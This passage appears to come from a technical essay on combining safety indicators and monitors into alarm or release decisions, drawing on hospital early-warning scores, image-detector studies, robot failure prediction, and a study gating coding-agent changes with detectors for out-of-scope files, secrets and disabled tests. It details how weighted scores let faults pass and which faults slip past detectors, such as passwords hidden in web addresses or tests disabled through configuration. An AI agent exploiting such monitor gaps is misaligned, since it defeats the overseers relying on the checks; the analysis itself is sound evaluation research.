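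### Learned scores against fixed points

NEWS uses fixed points that a nurse can add up by hand. *Statistical Modeling and Aggregate-Weighted Scoring Systems in Prediction of Mortality* (2019) reviewed six American studies that compared such points systems with learned scores. At a detection rate of 51%, the learned scores had a false-alarm rate of about 8% and the points systems about 13%. If 4% of patients deteriorate, the learned scores would produce 4.9 alerts per true case and the points systems 7.1.

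The average AUC was 0.80 for the learned scores and 0.73 for the points systems. Part of this gap comes from testing learned scores on the kind of patients they were fitted to. The review's estimate of the gap for a hospital adopting a score from elsewhere is about 0.05. The learned scores also used information that most points systems leave out, such as laboratory results and age, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from fitting the weights.

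A larger, later study found that learned scores vary a lot in performance. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared three commercial AI scores with three points systems on 362,926 hospital stays in Connecticut's Yale New Haven system. The AI score eCART had an AUC of 0.895, and the points system NEWS had 0.829. The other two AI scores did no better than NEWS, with AUCs of 0.828 for the Rothman Index and 0.808 for the Epic Deterioration Index, the most widely available of the three AI scores.

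At thresholds that detected about half of the cases, eCART's false-alarm rate was 2.8%, compared with 5.5% for NEWS and 8.5% for the Epic index. Over whole hospital stays, eCART would have raised alarms for 41,540 fewer patients than NEWS and missed only 66 more deteriorations. But eCART's first alarm typically came later, 22 hours before the patient deteriorated, compared with 31 hours for NEWS.

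Edelson and colleagues think eCART did better because it handles interactions between variables and uses dozens of additional inputs, including trends over time. An earlier version, version 2, had almost no advantage over NEWS. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (2025), its AUC was 0.775, compared with 0.766 for NEWS and 0.834 for version 5. One of the affiliations on the 2024 paper is AgileMD, which has a commercial interest in eCART and obtained US regulatory clearance for it.

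Two earlier studies elsewhere appeared to rank the Epic index above NEWS. The studies defined deterioration differently, and one of them counted calls to an emergency team as a bad outcome. If doctors made those calls partly because they saw a high Epic score, the index helped cause the events it was supposed to predict. So even in hospitals, the choice of outcome may change which score performs better.

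Adjusting a points system by expert judgement has a weaker record. NEWS2 added a separate oxygen scale for patients whose lungs fail to clear carbon dioxide. Pimentel (2018) tested NEWS2 on 1,394 admissions with this condition and found an AUC of 0.841, compared with 0.862 for the original NEWS. The change had a sensible medical reason, but it didn't improve prediction for the patients it was meant for.

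### Combining detectors for unfamiliar images

The scores in the hospital comparisons differ both in the information they use and in how they combine it. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the combining rule, because it gives several rules the same scores and compares them at the same false-alarm rate. The task was to recognise images that do not belong to a known collection, without having examples of such images. Each image had 24 scores, from six measures applied to four rotations of it.

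If they had known how much each score shifts for an unfamiliar image, the Neyman–Pearson lemma would have told them which weighted sum to use. They didn't, so they estimated each shift from the image itself and assumed only that it was at least 0.25 standard deviations. This is a generalised likelihood ratio test. With each score *x*ᵢ standardised so that higher means more unusual, it raises an alarm when

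Σ (*m*ᵢ*x*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ²/2), with *m*ᵢ = max(*x*ᵢ, 0.25),

is too high. A reading above 0.25 adds half its square to the total, so a 3 adds 4.5. A reading of −2 takes away only about 0.5, whereas in a plain sum it would cancel two thirds of the 3. The test therefore allows some compensation, but much less than a sum does. In the earlier five-indicator example, it would flag both the model with 1.5 everywhere and the model with a single 3 at a 5% false-alarm rate.

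Reehorst and Schniter compared it with four older rules: Fisher's method, Stouffer's (the plain sum), Bonferroni's (the smallest p-value, equivalent to separate limits) and Simes'. Simes' method also starts from the smallest p-value but can react to several moderately small ones. The first two columns of results use collections of everyday objects and of house numbers as the familiar images, and images from other collections as the unfamiliar ones. For the last column, the researchers held back one of ten object classes and used its images as the unfamiliar ones.

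| Rule | Object collection, 5% false alarms | House numbers, 5% false alarms | Held-back class, 25% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised likelihood ratio | 86.2% | 97.8% | 75.2% |
| Fisher | 86.2% | 97.8% | 73.3% |
| Stouffer | 86.3% | 97.6% | 73.7% |
| Simes | 80.1% | 95.2% | 74.3% |
| Bonferroni | 79.2% | 94.9% | 73.3% |

The three rules that add up evidence from every score did almost equally well on whole collections, and clearly better than Bonferroni's rule. With a held-back class, this advantage nearly disappeared, and Bonferroni's rule beat the likelihood ratio test on four of the ten classes. This is probably because an image from a different collection looks unusual on most of the scores, like a failure that shows up across many indicators. In the held-back class test, by contrast, one of the six scores was much more informative than the others.

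The choice of scores mattered more here than the choice of rule. Using only the four scores from the best measure, the likelihood ratio test detected 80.3% of images from held-back classes, five percentage points more than with all 24. The test estimates a shift for every score, so the other twenty, which were weaker, added mostly noise. Identifying the best four in advance would have required examples of the unfamiliar images.

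### Requiring two signals to agree

An evaluator can also require every signal to exceed its threshold before raising an alarm. Suppose two signals each have a false-alarm rate of 10% and a detection rate of 70%, and are independent of each other in both safe and unsafe cases. Requiring both gives a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 49%, while accepting either gives a false-alarm rate of 19% and a detection rate of 91%. Requiring both removes most of the false alarms but misses every failure that shows up in only one signal.

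*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses an agreement rule called FIPER to predict when a robot is about to fail. One of its two signals measures how unfamiliar the robot's situation is. The other measures how uncertain the robot's next movements are, by generating many possible movements for the same situation and checking how widely they vary. The researchers tested FIPER on five tasks, including stacking blocks, folding a rope and pushing a chair. They set a threshold for each signal using only successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each physical one.

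With thresholds that varied over the course of a run, the agreement rule detected 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successful runs. Raising an alarm on either signal detected every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs, which makes it nearly useless. With a stricter, constant threshold, the either-signal rule detected 93% of failures and flagged 57% of successful runs. But the agreement rule would have detected about 94% of failures if random alarms had been added until it also flagged 57% of successful runs.

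The agreement rule was right 78% of the time, averaged over failures and successes, compared with 74% for uncertain movements alone and 67% for unfamiliar situations alone. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the threshold type and time window that worked best on the same tasks. The agreement rule was also slower to raise an alarm than either signal alone. Römer and colleagues recommend raising an alarm on either signal when a failure could injure someone, because that rule misses fewer failures and responds sooner.

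FIPER succeeded by requiring its two signals to agree, but a sum of the signals might have done better. The published comparison included only the either-signal rule and each signal alone. A rule that requires agreement fails Birnbaum's condition when the indicators are normally distributed.

### What the successful cases have in common

In all these studies, researchers knew whether the patient died, whether the robot finished its task, or which collection the image came from, so they could check whether the alarms were right. The learned hospital scores also needed many past failures to fit their weights. The Yale comparison alone contained 16,693 deteriorations. The image test and FIPER needed no failures to set their thresholds, but researchers still needed failures to test whether the methods work.

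The failures were also fairly stable. Patients in different hospitals deteriorate in similar ways, and eCART's fifth version had the highest AUC in every hospital in its validation study. The robot failures came from changes that the researchers chose, such as different block sizes. A score that works under these conditions can still fail on a new kind of problem.

Tests of AI monitors on staged attacks can come close to these conditions. *Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* (2025) reports that combining monitors by likelihood ratio achieved more than twice the detection rate of a naive baseline in a code review test.

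None of these studies tested decisions about whether to release a model, where the same conditions are much harder to meet. Estimating a detection rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 100 failures, far more than a developer can get from its past releases. A developer could get enough labeled failures by deliberately training 100 unsafe models, but accidental failures might look different from these.

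## What if the assumed model of failure is wrong?

The Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees the best detection rate only if the evaluator has assumed the right model of failure. In the five-indicator example, where a failure raised every indicator by one standard deviation, the sum detected 46% of unsafe models and separate limits detected 14%. With a different kind of failure, separate limits detect more than the sum.

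### One indicator shifts by three standard deviations

Suppose every unsafe model has a concentrated failure, which raises the mean of one indicator to 3 and leaves the other four as they are in safe models. The evaluator doesn't know which indicator will be raised. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the thresholds are still 5.20 for the sum and 2.88 for each separate limit.

- The sum now averages 3 among unsafe models. Its threshold is (5.20 − 3) / 2.236 = 0.98 standard deviations higher, so it detects about 16% of them.
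- The affected indicator exceeds its limit about 55% of the time. The other four rarely exceed theirs, so separate limits detect about 55% in total.

The other four readings add only noise to the sum. Half the time they add up to less than zero and offset part of the bad reading. For the sum to also detect 55% of these failures, the failure would have to raise its one indicator by 5.5 standard deviations. More indicators make this worse. With twenty, the sum detects 5% of concentrated failures and separate limits detect 39%.

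Failures can also fall between the two extremes.

| Failure | Detected by the sum at 1% false alarms | Detected by separate limits at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Five indicators shift by 1 | 46% | 14% |
| Three indicators shift by 1.5 | 38% | 24% |
| Two indicators shift by 2 | 30% | 35% |
| One indicator shifts by 3 | 16% | 55% |

### The best score when the affected indicator is unknown

If failures always affected the first indicator, the log likelihood ratio would be 3*x*₁ − 4.5. The best rule would then be a single limit of 2.33 on that indicator, which would detect 75% of unsafe models.

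If each of the five is equally likely to be the affected one, the probability of a set of readings among unsafe models is the average of its probabilities in the five cases. Dividing by the probability among safe models gives

*L*(*x*) = [exp(3*x*₁ − 4.5) + … + exp(3*x*₅ − 4.5)] / 5.

This is still a single score, but the largest reading dominates it. A reading of 3 contributes 90 to the sum in brackets, a reading of 2 contributes 4.5, and a reading of 0 contributes 0.01. The model with a single 3 and four zeros therefore has a ratio of 18. The model with 1.5 on every indicator has a ratio of exactly 1, so its readings are no evidence of this kind of failure. Under the spread failure model, their ratios were 1.6 and 148, respectively.

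Good readings can hardly compensate for a bad one here. If the other four readings fell from 0 to −3, the ratio of 18 would drop by less than 0.1%. The score therefore behaves almost like the maximum, and it also detects about 55% of unsafe models at a 1% false-alarm rate. An evaluator who uses separate limits loses almost nothing. Knowing in advance which indicator will shift would help far more than combining the indicators.

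### Which rule suits which failure

Evaluators rarely know whether a failure will be spread out or concentrated. *Combine and Conquer* (2024), which combines detectors of unfamiliar inputs, therefore uses general methods for combining p-values. The table applies four of these methods to the two example models. A combined p-value of 1% means that at most 1% of safe models would look at least as alarming by that method.

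| Rule | Combined p-value, 1.5 on all five | Combined p-value, 3 on one and 0 on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Stouffer's sum | 0.04% | 9.0% |
| Fisher's method | 0.25% | 4.3% |
| Generalised likelihood ratio | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| Smallest p-value with Bonferroni correction | 33% | 0.7% |

Stouffer's plain sum suits failures that are spread across the indicators. *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* quotes a rule of thumb from two psychologists that Stouffer's method gives a smaller combined p-value than Fisher's when the separate p-values are similar. This is consistent with the first column.

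Heard and Rubin-Delanchy show that Fisher's method is exactly optimal for exponentially distributed measurements, such as waiting times, whose average rises in a failure. They suggest it for positive measurements that rise in a failure, and Stouffer's sum for roughly normal ones. Many safety indicators are rates close to zero with a few high values, so Fisher's method may suit them better than a plain sum. It also has an optimality result for when the evidence behind each p-value grows without limit. But *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* (2022) reports that, with realistic amounts of data, the method can perform poorly when only some of the indicators carry a signal.

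The Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of indicators, here 0.135% × 5 ≈ 0.7%. It is equivalent to setting a separate limit on each indicator, and it keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the intended level even if the indicators are correlated. It suits concentrated failures because it uses only the worst reading.

The generalised likelihood ratio estimates each shift from the reading itself. The table uses a version that omits the minimum shift Reehorst and Schniter assumed, so a positive reading adds half its square to the score and a negative one adds nothing. Some such compromise is necessary because, as they explain, the best weights depend on the direction of the shifts, so with more than one indicator no test is best for every direction.

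Higher criticism counts how many readings are moderately unusual. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told his students a story about a young psychologist. The psychologist was proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce about 12.5. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, developed this into a test that tries many significance levels. With the *n* p-values sorted from smallest to largest, the score is the highest value of

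√*n* (*i*/*n* − *p*₍ᵢ₎) / √(*p*₍ᵢ₎(1 − *p*₍ᵢ₎)),

where *p*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest. This compares the share of p-values at or below each level with the share expected by chance.

One of their simulations has a million readings, and a failure raises 1,000 of them by 2.04 standard deviations. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a limit on the sum of the readings would detect this failure about 39% of the time, and a limit on the largest reading about 17%. Counting the readings above 4.08 standard deviations works much better, because about 23 safe readings exceed that level by chance, give or take 5, and the failure adds about 21 more.

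A monitor that reviews a million completions has a similar problem when a small share of them are slightly suspicious. But no developer has a million safety indicators, and with five or twenty there are few results to count. Donoho and Jin's theory describes what happens as the number of tests grows without limit, and they leave open how well it describes small samples.

*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) gives rough boundaries between the rules when there are very many indicators. With 10,000 indicators, summing the squared readings is close to optimal if a failure affects more than about 100 of them, and taking the largest reading is close to optimal if it affects fewer than about 10. Higher criticism also covers the range between, where both of the other rules can fail.

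### What a minimax choice protects against

An evaluator who can't say which failures are likely can make a minimax choice, which means picking the rule whose worst result is as good as possible. The choice depends on which set of failures the evaluator wants to guard against. Arias-Castro and colleagues describe two such sets. The sum of squares gives the highest guaranteed detection rate against all failures whose squared shifts add up to at least a given amount. With very many indicators, the largest reading gives the highest guaranteed rate against all failures that shift at least one indicator by at least a given amount. The hardest of these to detect is a failure that shifts a single indicator by exactly that amount. With 10,000 indicators, the sum of squares detects such a failure reliably only if the shift is at least around 10 standard deviations, compared with around 4.3 for the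 largest reading.

If the spread failure and the concentrated failure are the only ones possible in the five-indicator example, the sum's worst detection rate is 16% and the separate limits' worst rate is 14%. A minimax choice between the two methods therefore narrowly favours the sum.

That comparison ignores how well the evaluator could have done in each case. In *Minimax regret and monotone optimality in multiple testing*, Li and Dong (2026) instead minimise the largest regret, for drug trials in which a treatment may help everyone or only a subgroup. Regret is how much detection a test loses compared with the test a researcher would have used if they had known which claim mattered. By a similar measure, the sum has a regret of 39 percentage points when the failure is concentrated, and separate limits have a regret of 32 points when it is spread, so separate limits are the better choice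 by this standard.

The evaluator can also use a third score, the average of the likelihood ratios for the two failures, which has the highest possible average detection rate across them. That rate is above 41%, because splitting the false-alarm allowance equally between the sum and the separate limits already achieves 41%. The sum alone averages 31%, and separate limits alone average 35%.

A minimax rule offers no guarantee against failures outside the chosen set. The set can't usefully include every failure, however small, because if it includes shifts close to zero, any rule's guaranteed detection rate is close to its false-alarm rate, and the criterion no longer helps to choose between rules.

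### Negative weights

A score can also fail by treating dangerous behaviour as reassuring. In the earlier example of two indicators with a correlation of 0.5, the best score gave the second indicator a negative weight, but the gain in detection was small. A higher correlation makes the gain harder to give up. Suppose that unsafe models are higher by 1 on the first indicator and by 0.2 on the second, as before, and that the correlation is now 0.8. With two indicators, the best weights are proportional to

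*δ*₁ − *ρδ*₂ = 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84 and *δ*₂ − *ρδ*₁ = 0.2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.60.

The second weight is negative whenever the correlation *ρ* is higher than the ratio of the shifts, *δ*₂/*δ*₁, which is 0.2 here. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives the equivalent condition for ordinary regression with two predictors.

The second indicator corrects the first, as in a medical example from *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024). A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A model can then predict the disease better by using age to correct the blood pressure reading. Statisticians call age a suppressor variable here.

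At a 1% false-alarm rate, the first indicator alone detects 9% of unsafe models, and the best weighted sum of the two detects 18%. But the likelihood ratio is 7.4 for a model with readings of 2 and 1, and 0.26 for a model with readings of 2 and 3. A developer using this score could therefore turn an alarming result into a reassuring one by making the model worse on the second indicator.

The second of these models is more likely to be safe if the assumed model of failure is right. But if the assumption is wrong, the negative weight can make the rule miss real failures. A failure that raised only the second indicator, by 3, would lower the score so much that the rule would almost never detect it, and flagging 1% of models at random would detect it more often.

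### Monotonicity constraints and their cost

The usual remedy is a monotonicity constraint, which requires that the score never falls when one indicator gets worse and the others stay the same. For a weighted sum, this means no negative weights. Other learned scores need the constraint too. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, trained a neural network on data from 19,064 law students to predict who would pass the bar exam from their university grades and admission test scores. At some test scores, it predicted that students with a grade average of 2.7 were more likely to pass than students with 3.5.

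They then trained a simpler model that could never penalise a higher grade or test score. It was right 94.97% of the time on new students, compared with 94.89% for both the same model without those constraints and the neural network. Accuracy also changed little in their other two experiments with real data. They warn that accuracy can fall if the data are biased.

Kriuk (2026) proves in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* that the constraint never reduces performance more than dropping the constrained indicators would. A score that ignores an indicator never falls when that indicator gets worse, so it satisfies the constraint. The best constrained score is therefore at least as good as the best score without those indicators. The loss reaches this limit in the two-indicator example, where the best weighted sum without negative weights gives the second indicator a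 weight of zero and the detection rate falls from 18% back to 9%.

The accuracy lost by adding a constraint therefore depends heavily on the model's other inputs. Kriuk trained models to predict how severe wildfires would be, and required the predictions to move in the expected direction with four weather measurements. On an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, this requirement lowered the score by 0.047 when the model's inputs included location and by 0.347 when they didn't. An evaluator who finds that a constraint barely reduces accuracy may only have learned that other indicators carry the same information.

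Statisticians disagree about whether tests should be monotone. *A test for equality of multinomial distributions vs increasing convex order* reports that a referee had misgivings about its claim that monotonicity is desirable. The likelihood ratio test is not monotone in that problem. The case for requiring monotonicity is stronger in safety work, because the failure model is a guess and developers have an interest in lowering the score. Li and Dong also require it, after finding that a higher result on one measure can lower the likelihood ratio for the other.

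The constraint doesn't guarantee that a worse reading triggers an alarm. If the second indicator has a weight of zero, the score detects only 1% of failures that affect that indicator alone, which is the same as the score's false-alarm rate. To detect more of them, the evaluator has to set a minimum weight for the indicator or give it its own limit.

### Few labelled failures, or the wrong ones

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator knows how much each indicator shifts. A learned score has to estimate the shifts from labelled failures. With *n* labelled failures, each estimated shift has a typical error of 1/√*n*. If the *k* indicators are independent and the evaluator knows exactly how safe models behave, these errors reduce the separation between safe and unsafe models from *D* to roughly

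*D*² / √(*D*² + *k*/*n*).

Both columns of the table start from the same true separation, and a score with the correct weights would detect 46% in either case.

| Labelled failures | Five indicators, each shifting by 1 | Twenty indicators, each shifting by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 15% |
| 5 | 39% | 25% |
| 20 | 44% | 39% |
| 100 | 46% | 45% |

A developer with five known failures and twenty indicators therefore loses almost half of the possible detection rate. Real scores would probably do worse, because the evaluator also has to estimate the correlations.

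Training the score on models made unsafe on purpose gives it more examples, but can also make it miss other kinds of failure. Suppose a developer trains models to comply with harmful requests, and this raises only the harmful compliance indicator, by 3 standard deviations. The learned score will put almost all its weight on that indicator. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it will detect 75% of other models built the same way. But if a natural failure raises only the deception rating by 3 standard deviations, the score will detect 1% of the affected models, while separate limits would still detect 55%. Training or testing the score on another thousand models of the original kind would not help.

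A model instructed to misbehave may mention those instructions in its reasoning, and a score trained on its outputs may learn to detect the mention rather than the misbehaviour. Known natural failures are also a biased sample, because they include only the ones that some existing check caught.

One remedy is to add invented failures to the training data, for example by taking readings from safe models and raising one indicator at a time. This only works if the score has a suitable form. Logistic regression fitted to such cases would give all five indicators equal weights, so it would reproduce the plain sum and detect 16% of concentrated failures, however many cases it was trained on. A more flexible formula, such as a neural network, could learn the average of exponentials.

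### Equal weights

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that people with few past cases should often not fit weights. Instead, they should choose indicators they know to be relevant, put them on a common scale, decide from general knowledge which direction is bad for each, and add them up. In several datasets on students and patients, he found that equal weights often predicted new cases about as well as weights fitted by regression, and sometimes better.

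Equal weights have no fitting error, and weights that are somewhat wrong detect only slightly fewer failures than the correct ones. Suppose one of five independent indicators shifts twice as much as each of the others, and the correct weights again detect 46% of failures. Equal weights detect 42%, and weights fitted to five labelled failures detect about 39%, so the evaluator does better here with equal weights.

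That advantage disappears when the indicators differ a lot in importance. If one shifts by 2 and the other four by 0.5, equal weights detect 30% of failures. Weights fitted to two labelled failures detect about as many, and weights fitted to five detect 39%, if future failures resemble the labelled ones. Equal weights also don't help with a concentrated failure, because they give the same plain sum that detected 16%.

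The evaluator must also know which direction is bad for every indicator, which is not obvious for refusals. The choice of indicators still acts as a choice of weights. If four of the five indicators were near-copies of the same jailbreak test, the sum would count that test four times. The sum's detection rate for a failure that raised only the fifth indicator by 3 would then fall from 16% to about 5%.

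## When do a weighted score and separate limits give the same answer?

A weighted score and a set of separate limits make the same decision on every case when the indicators are yes-or-no signals and the score's threshold is so low that any single signal raises an alarm. When the score is used to rank systems, no threshold can prevent a weighted average from favouring a system that is worse on the most important indicator.

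### Why any weighted average can favour the worse system

In the earlier example based on *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, an equal-weight average favoured the system with the worst possible critical reading. A weighted average can also favour the system with the worse critical reading when the critical indicator has most of the weight. Suppose a score gives a weight of 0.8 to harmful compliance, the critical indicator, and 0.2 to over-refusal, and both run from 0 to 1. System A has 0.6 on harmful compliance and 0 on over-refusal, so its average is 0.48. System B has 0.4 on harmful compliance and 1 on over-refusal, so its average is 0.32 + 0.20 = 0.52. The score ranks A as safer, although A complies with 50% more harmful requests.

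The same construction works for any weights. Let the critical indicator have weight *w*, so the other weights add up to 1 − *w*. System A has a reading of *a* on the critical indicator and 0 on the rest, which gives an average of *wa*. System B has a lower critical reading, *b*, but 1 on the rest, which gives *wb* + 1 − *w*. A gets the lower average whenever

*w*(*a* − *b*) < 1 − *w*.

If any other indicator has a positive weight, the right-hand side is above zero, so some *a* greater than *b* always satisfies the condition. The inequality also shows that the average can hide a difference of any size if the critical indicator has less than half the weight. With a weight of 0.8, the average can hide a difference of up to 0.25. With a weight of 0.99, it can hide only up to 0.01, but the other indicators then have little effect on the average.

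The weights in an average set how much of one indicator offsets a given change in another, though people often choose them by asking how important each indicator is. JRC's *Aggregation rules* (2018), a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, makes this distinction. With weights of 0.8 on harmful compliance and 0.2 on over-refusal, a rise of 0.1 in harmful compliance worsens the score as much as a rise of 0.4 in over-refusal. An evaluator who calls harmful compliance "four times as important" may not have meant to accept that trade-off.

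How much a gain on one indicator offsets a loss on another also depends on their scales. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that a gain of 0.05 doesn't necessarily mean the same thing on two scores just because both run from 0 to 1. Equal weights can also have unequal effects. If jailbreak success ranges from 0 to 0.6 across models and sandbox escapes only from 0 to 0.03, an equal-weight average will rank the models almost entirely by jailbreak success.

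### The threshold and the smallest weight

A rule that only has to allow or refuse an action can prevent compensation with a low enough threshold. For yes-or-no signals, Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, works out exactly how low it has to be. Each detector gives a signal *m*ᵢ, which is 1 if it finds a problem and 0 if it doesn't. Hard limits refuse the action if any signal is 1. The weighted sum refuses it if

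*w*₁*m*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*m*ₖ ≥ *τ*,

where the weights and the threshold *τ* are all positive. Suppose also that, for each detector, the set of cases includes one in which that detector alone finds a problem. The two rules then agree on every case if and only if *τ* is no greater than the smallest weight.

The proof has three parts:

- If no detector finds a problem, the sum is 0, which is below *τ*, so both rules allow the action.
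- If *τ* is no greater than the smallest weight, one positive signal is enough to bring the sum up to *τ*. Both rules then refuse every action with a positive signal.
- If *τ* is greater than some detector's weight, consider the case in which only that detector finds a problem. The sum stays below *τ* and allows the action, while the hard limits refuse it.

Zabolotnii's main example has weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. Three signals can be positive in seven combinations, and hard limits refuse all seven.

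| Refusal threshold | Combinations the sum refuses | Combinations the sum allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | 7 | None |
| 0.30 | 6 | Third signal alone |
| 0.45 | 5 | Second or third alone |
| 0.55 | 4 | Any one alone |
| 0.60 | 3 | Any one alone; second and third together |
| 0.75 | 2 | All but the first two together and all three |
| 1.00 | 1 | All but all three |

The requirement that each detector sometimes fires alone affects which thresholds work. If the third detector only ever fired alongside another one, a threshold of 0.30 would also match the hard limits. But an evaluator who uses that threshold for this reason is assuming that no future failure will set off the third detector alone.

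Adding a signal to a weighted score can make it give a different answer from separate limits. Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and a developer adds a fourth signal with a weight of 0.20, shrinking the other weights by a fifth so that all four add up to 1. The second signal's weight falls from 0.30 to 0.24, so it can no longer stop an action alone, whereas adding a hard limit wouldn't affect the existing ones. With twenty equally weighted signals, the threshold can be at most 0.05 if each signal must be able to stop an action alone.

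*One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) gives an equivalent condition for scores where higher is safer. For example, if three checks each contribute 1 point and approval requires at least 2.5, an action that fails one check scores at most 2 and is always blocked. Besanson first claimed that any score that rises with every check could allow an action to be approved despite a failed check, but withdrew the claim after a reviewer found this counterexample.

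His checks can also give answers between approval and refusal. A check that refers the decision to a human holds the action but still scores 0.25. When he counted these answers as failures, the condition predicted incorrectly for 25 of 800 random combinations of weights and threshold. At the worst setting on his main grid, the weighted score approved 48 of the 98 possible sets of answers in which at least one check held the action.

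With continuous readings, no weighted sum with several positive weights exactly matches separate limits. Suppose each of the three signals is a probability with a limit of 0.5, and the third has a weight of 0.25. To refuse an action that reads 0.5 on the third signal and 0 on the others, the sum's threshold must be at most 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The sum then also refuses an action that reads 0.2 on all three signals, which separate limits would allow.

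### 174 coding-agent cases

Zabolotnii compared the rules using file changes that a coding agent might propose. One detector checked whether the change went outside the agent's permitted files, another checked for passwords and other secrets, and a third checked for changes that disable tests. The 174 constructed cases were 87 faults and 87 similar but harmless changes. The correct response was to block 63 of the faults outright and send the other 24, which moved or skipped tests, to a human reviewer.

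The weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, with a threshold of 0.6, come from an introductory example in the documentation of TypeSafe, a company that sells AI evaluators. The example adds three weighted probabilities to decide whether to quarantine a message. A message that is 85% likely to be asking for a password scores only 0.45 × 0.85 ≈ 0.38 on that signal, so it is not quarantined. TypeSafe's guide to safety filters sets a separate threshold for each hazard instead.

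| Rule | Faults to block that it allowed, of 63 | Faults to review that it allowed, of 24 | Harmless changes that it refused, of 87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limits | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted sum, published settings | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, tuned in hindsight | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Basic permission check | 38 | 24 | 0 |

With the published settings, the weighted sum stopped only seven faults. All seven renamed a test file in a way that set off both the first and third detectors, for a total of 0.70. Every other fault set off only one detector, and no single weight reaches the threshold of 0.6. A threshold of 0.4 would have caught every fault that set off the first detector, but none that set off only the second or third.

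The tuned sum made the same decision as the hard limits on every case, including both false alarms, where the second detector wrongly flagged encoded text as a secret. Zabolotnii tried all six ways of assigning the three weights to the detectors, each with 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. Of these 114 combinations, only the 30 with thresholds of 0.25 or less matched the hard limits. That share depends on which combinations he tested, so it doesn't measure how often companies choose bad settings.

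The study therefore shows that the published threshold was too high for these signals, but not that sums are unsafe. The table also makes the hard limits look better than they first were. In the first run, they allowed seven of the 24 faults that needed review. Zabolotnii then improved the detector for disabled tests and reran the same cases, so the zeros in the table come from the cases that had exposed the detector's gaps.

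### Faults that no detector sees

To test the detectors on cases he hadn't written, Zabolotnii had an OpenAI model write 124 more (79 faults and 45 harmless changes). He gave the model the policy and a description of the three checks, but not the detectors or the earlier cases.

The hard limits allowed 35 of the 79 faults. The tuned sum allowed exactly the same ones, and the sum with the published settings allowed 78. Zabolotnii went through the 35 individually:

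- Two got through because the test set-up hadn't created a link that the change was supposed to contain. The limits refused both once the link existed.
- Eleven contained obviously fake passwords, which the detector ignores on purpose.
- Six weakened a check inside a test, which the detector wasn't built to notice.
- Sixteen were real misses. Eight switched off tests through configuration or similar means, seven hid passwords in web addresses or split them across lines, and one used unusual characters in a file path.

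Excluding the fake passwords and the weakened checks, the limits missed 16 of 62 faults, or 26%. Both rules use the same three signals, so both miss any fault that sets off none of those signals. Only a better or additional detector would catch such a fault.

Neither rule uses earlier events, which can matter as much as the current signals. For instance, an agent may edit a change after a reviewer has approved it. Zabolotnii wrote 18 such sequences and tested rules on them. Hard limits based only on the current state gave the expected step in 12, while a version that tied each approval to a particular draft did so in all 18. He also wrote the expected answers, so this only confirms that the second version works as he designed it.

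All of these cases are synthetic, and the main comparison uses one author's detectors, which give only yes-or-no outputs. Other researchers can't rerun it because the detectors are private. The proposition doesn't depend on the cases, but it doesn't show whether the detectors check for the right things. The study also didn't measure how much trouble false alarms would cause in real use, where refusing two harmless changes in 87 might be a serious nuisance.

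### How much compensation each kind of mean allows

An evaluator who wants a single score with less compensation can replace the ordinary average with another mean. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, describes a family that contains the common ones:

*M*ₚ = [(*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₖᵖ) / *k*]^(1/*p*).

The formula gives the arithmetic mean when *p* = 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum as *p* approaches −∞. Lowering *p* reduces how much a high score on one indicator can compensate for a low score on another.

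These means are stricter only if high values are good, so each reading *x* is first converted to a safety value *s* = 1 − *x*. The table shows 1 minus the mean of these safety values, so that a higher result is again more worrying. The three models are invented.

| Mean of the safety values | 0.3 on all five indicators | 0.9 on one, 0.1 on the other four | 0.9 on one, 0 on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
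| Arithmetic | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Geometric | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Harmonic | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The arithmetic mean ranks the model with one very bad reading as safer than the model with 0.3 everywhere, and the other three means reverse that ranking. The last two columns show how much the other indicators can compensate for a very bad one. Improving four of them from 0.1 to 0 lowers the arithmetic result by 0.08 and the harmonic result by only 0.01. The minimum doesn't change, because it depends only on the worst reading, as separate limits with a common threshold do.

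*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the geometric mean non-compensatory. Caperna (2023), in *Aggregation methods*, more accurately calls it "less-compensatory". With more indicators, low risks on some can offset a high risk on another much more. If a model has a risk of 0.9 on one of twenty indicators and 0 on the rest, its score based on the geometric mean is only 0.11, so it again looks safer than a model with 0.3 on every indicator. Its score based on the harmonic mean is 0.31, barely worse than the other model's 0.30.

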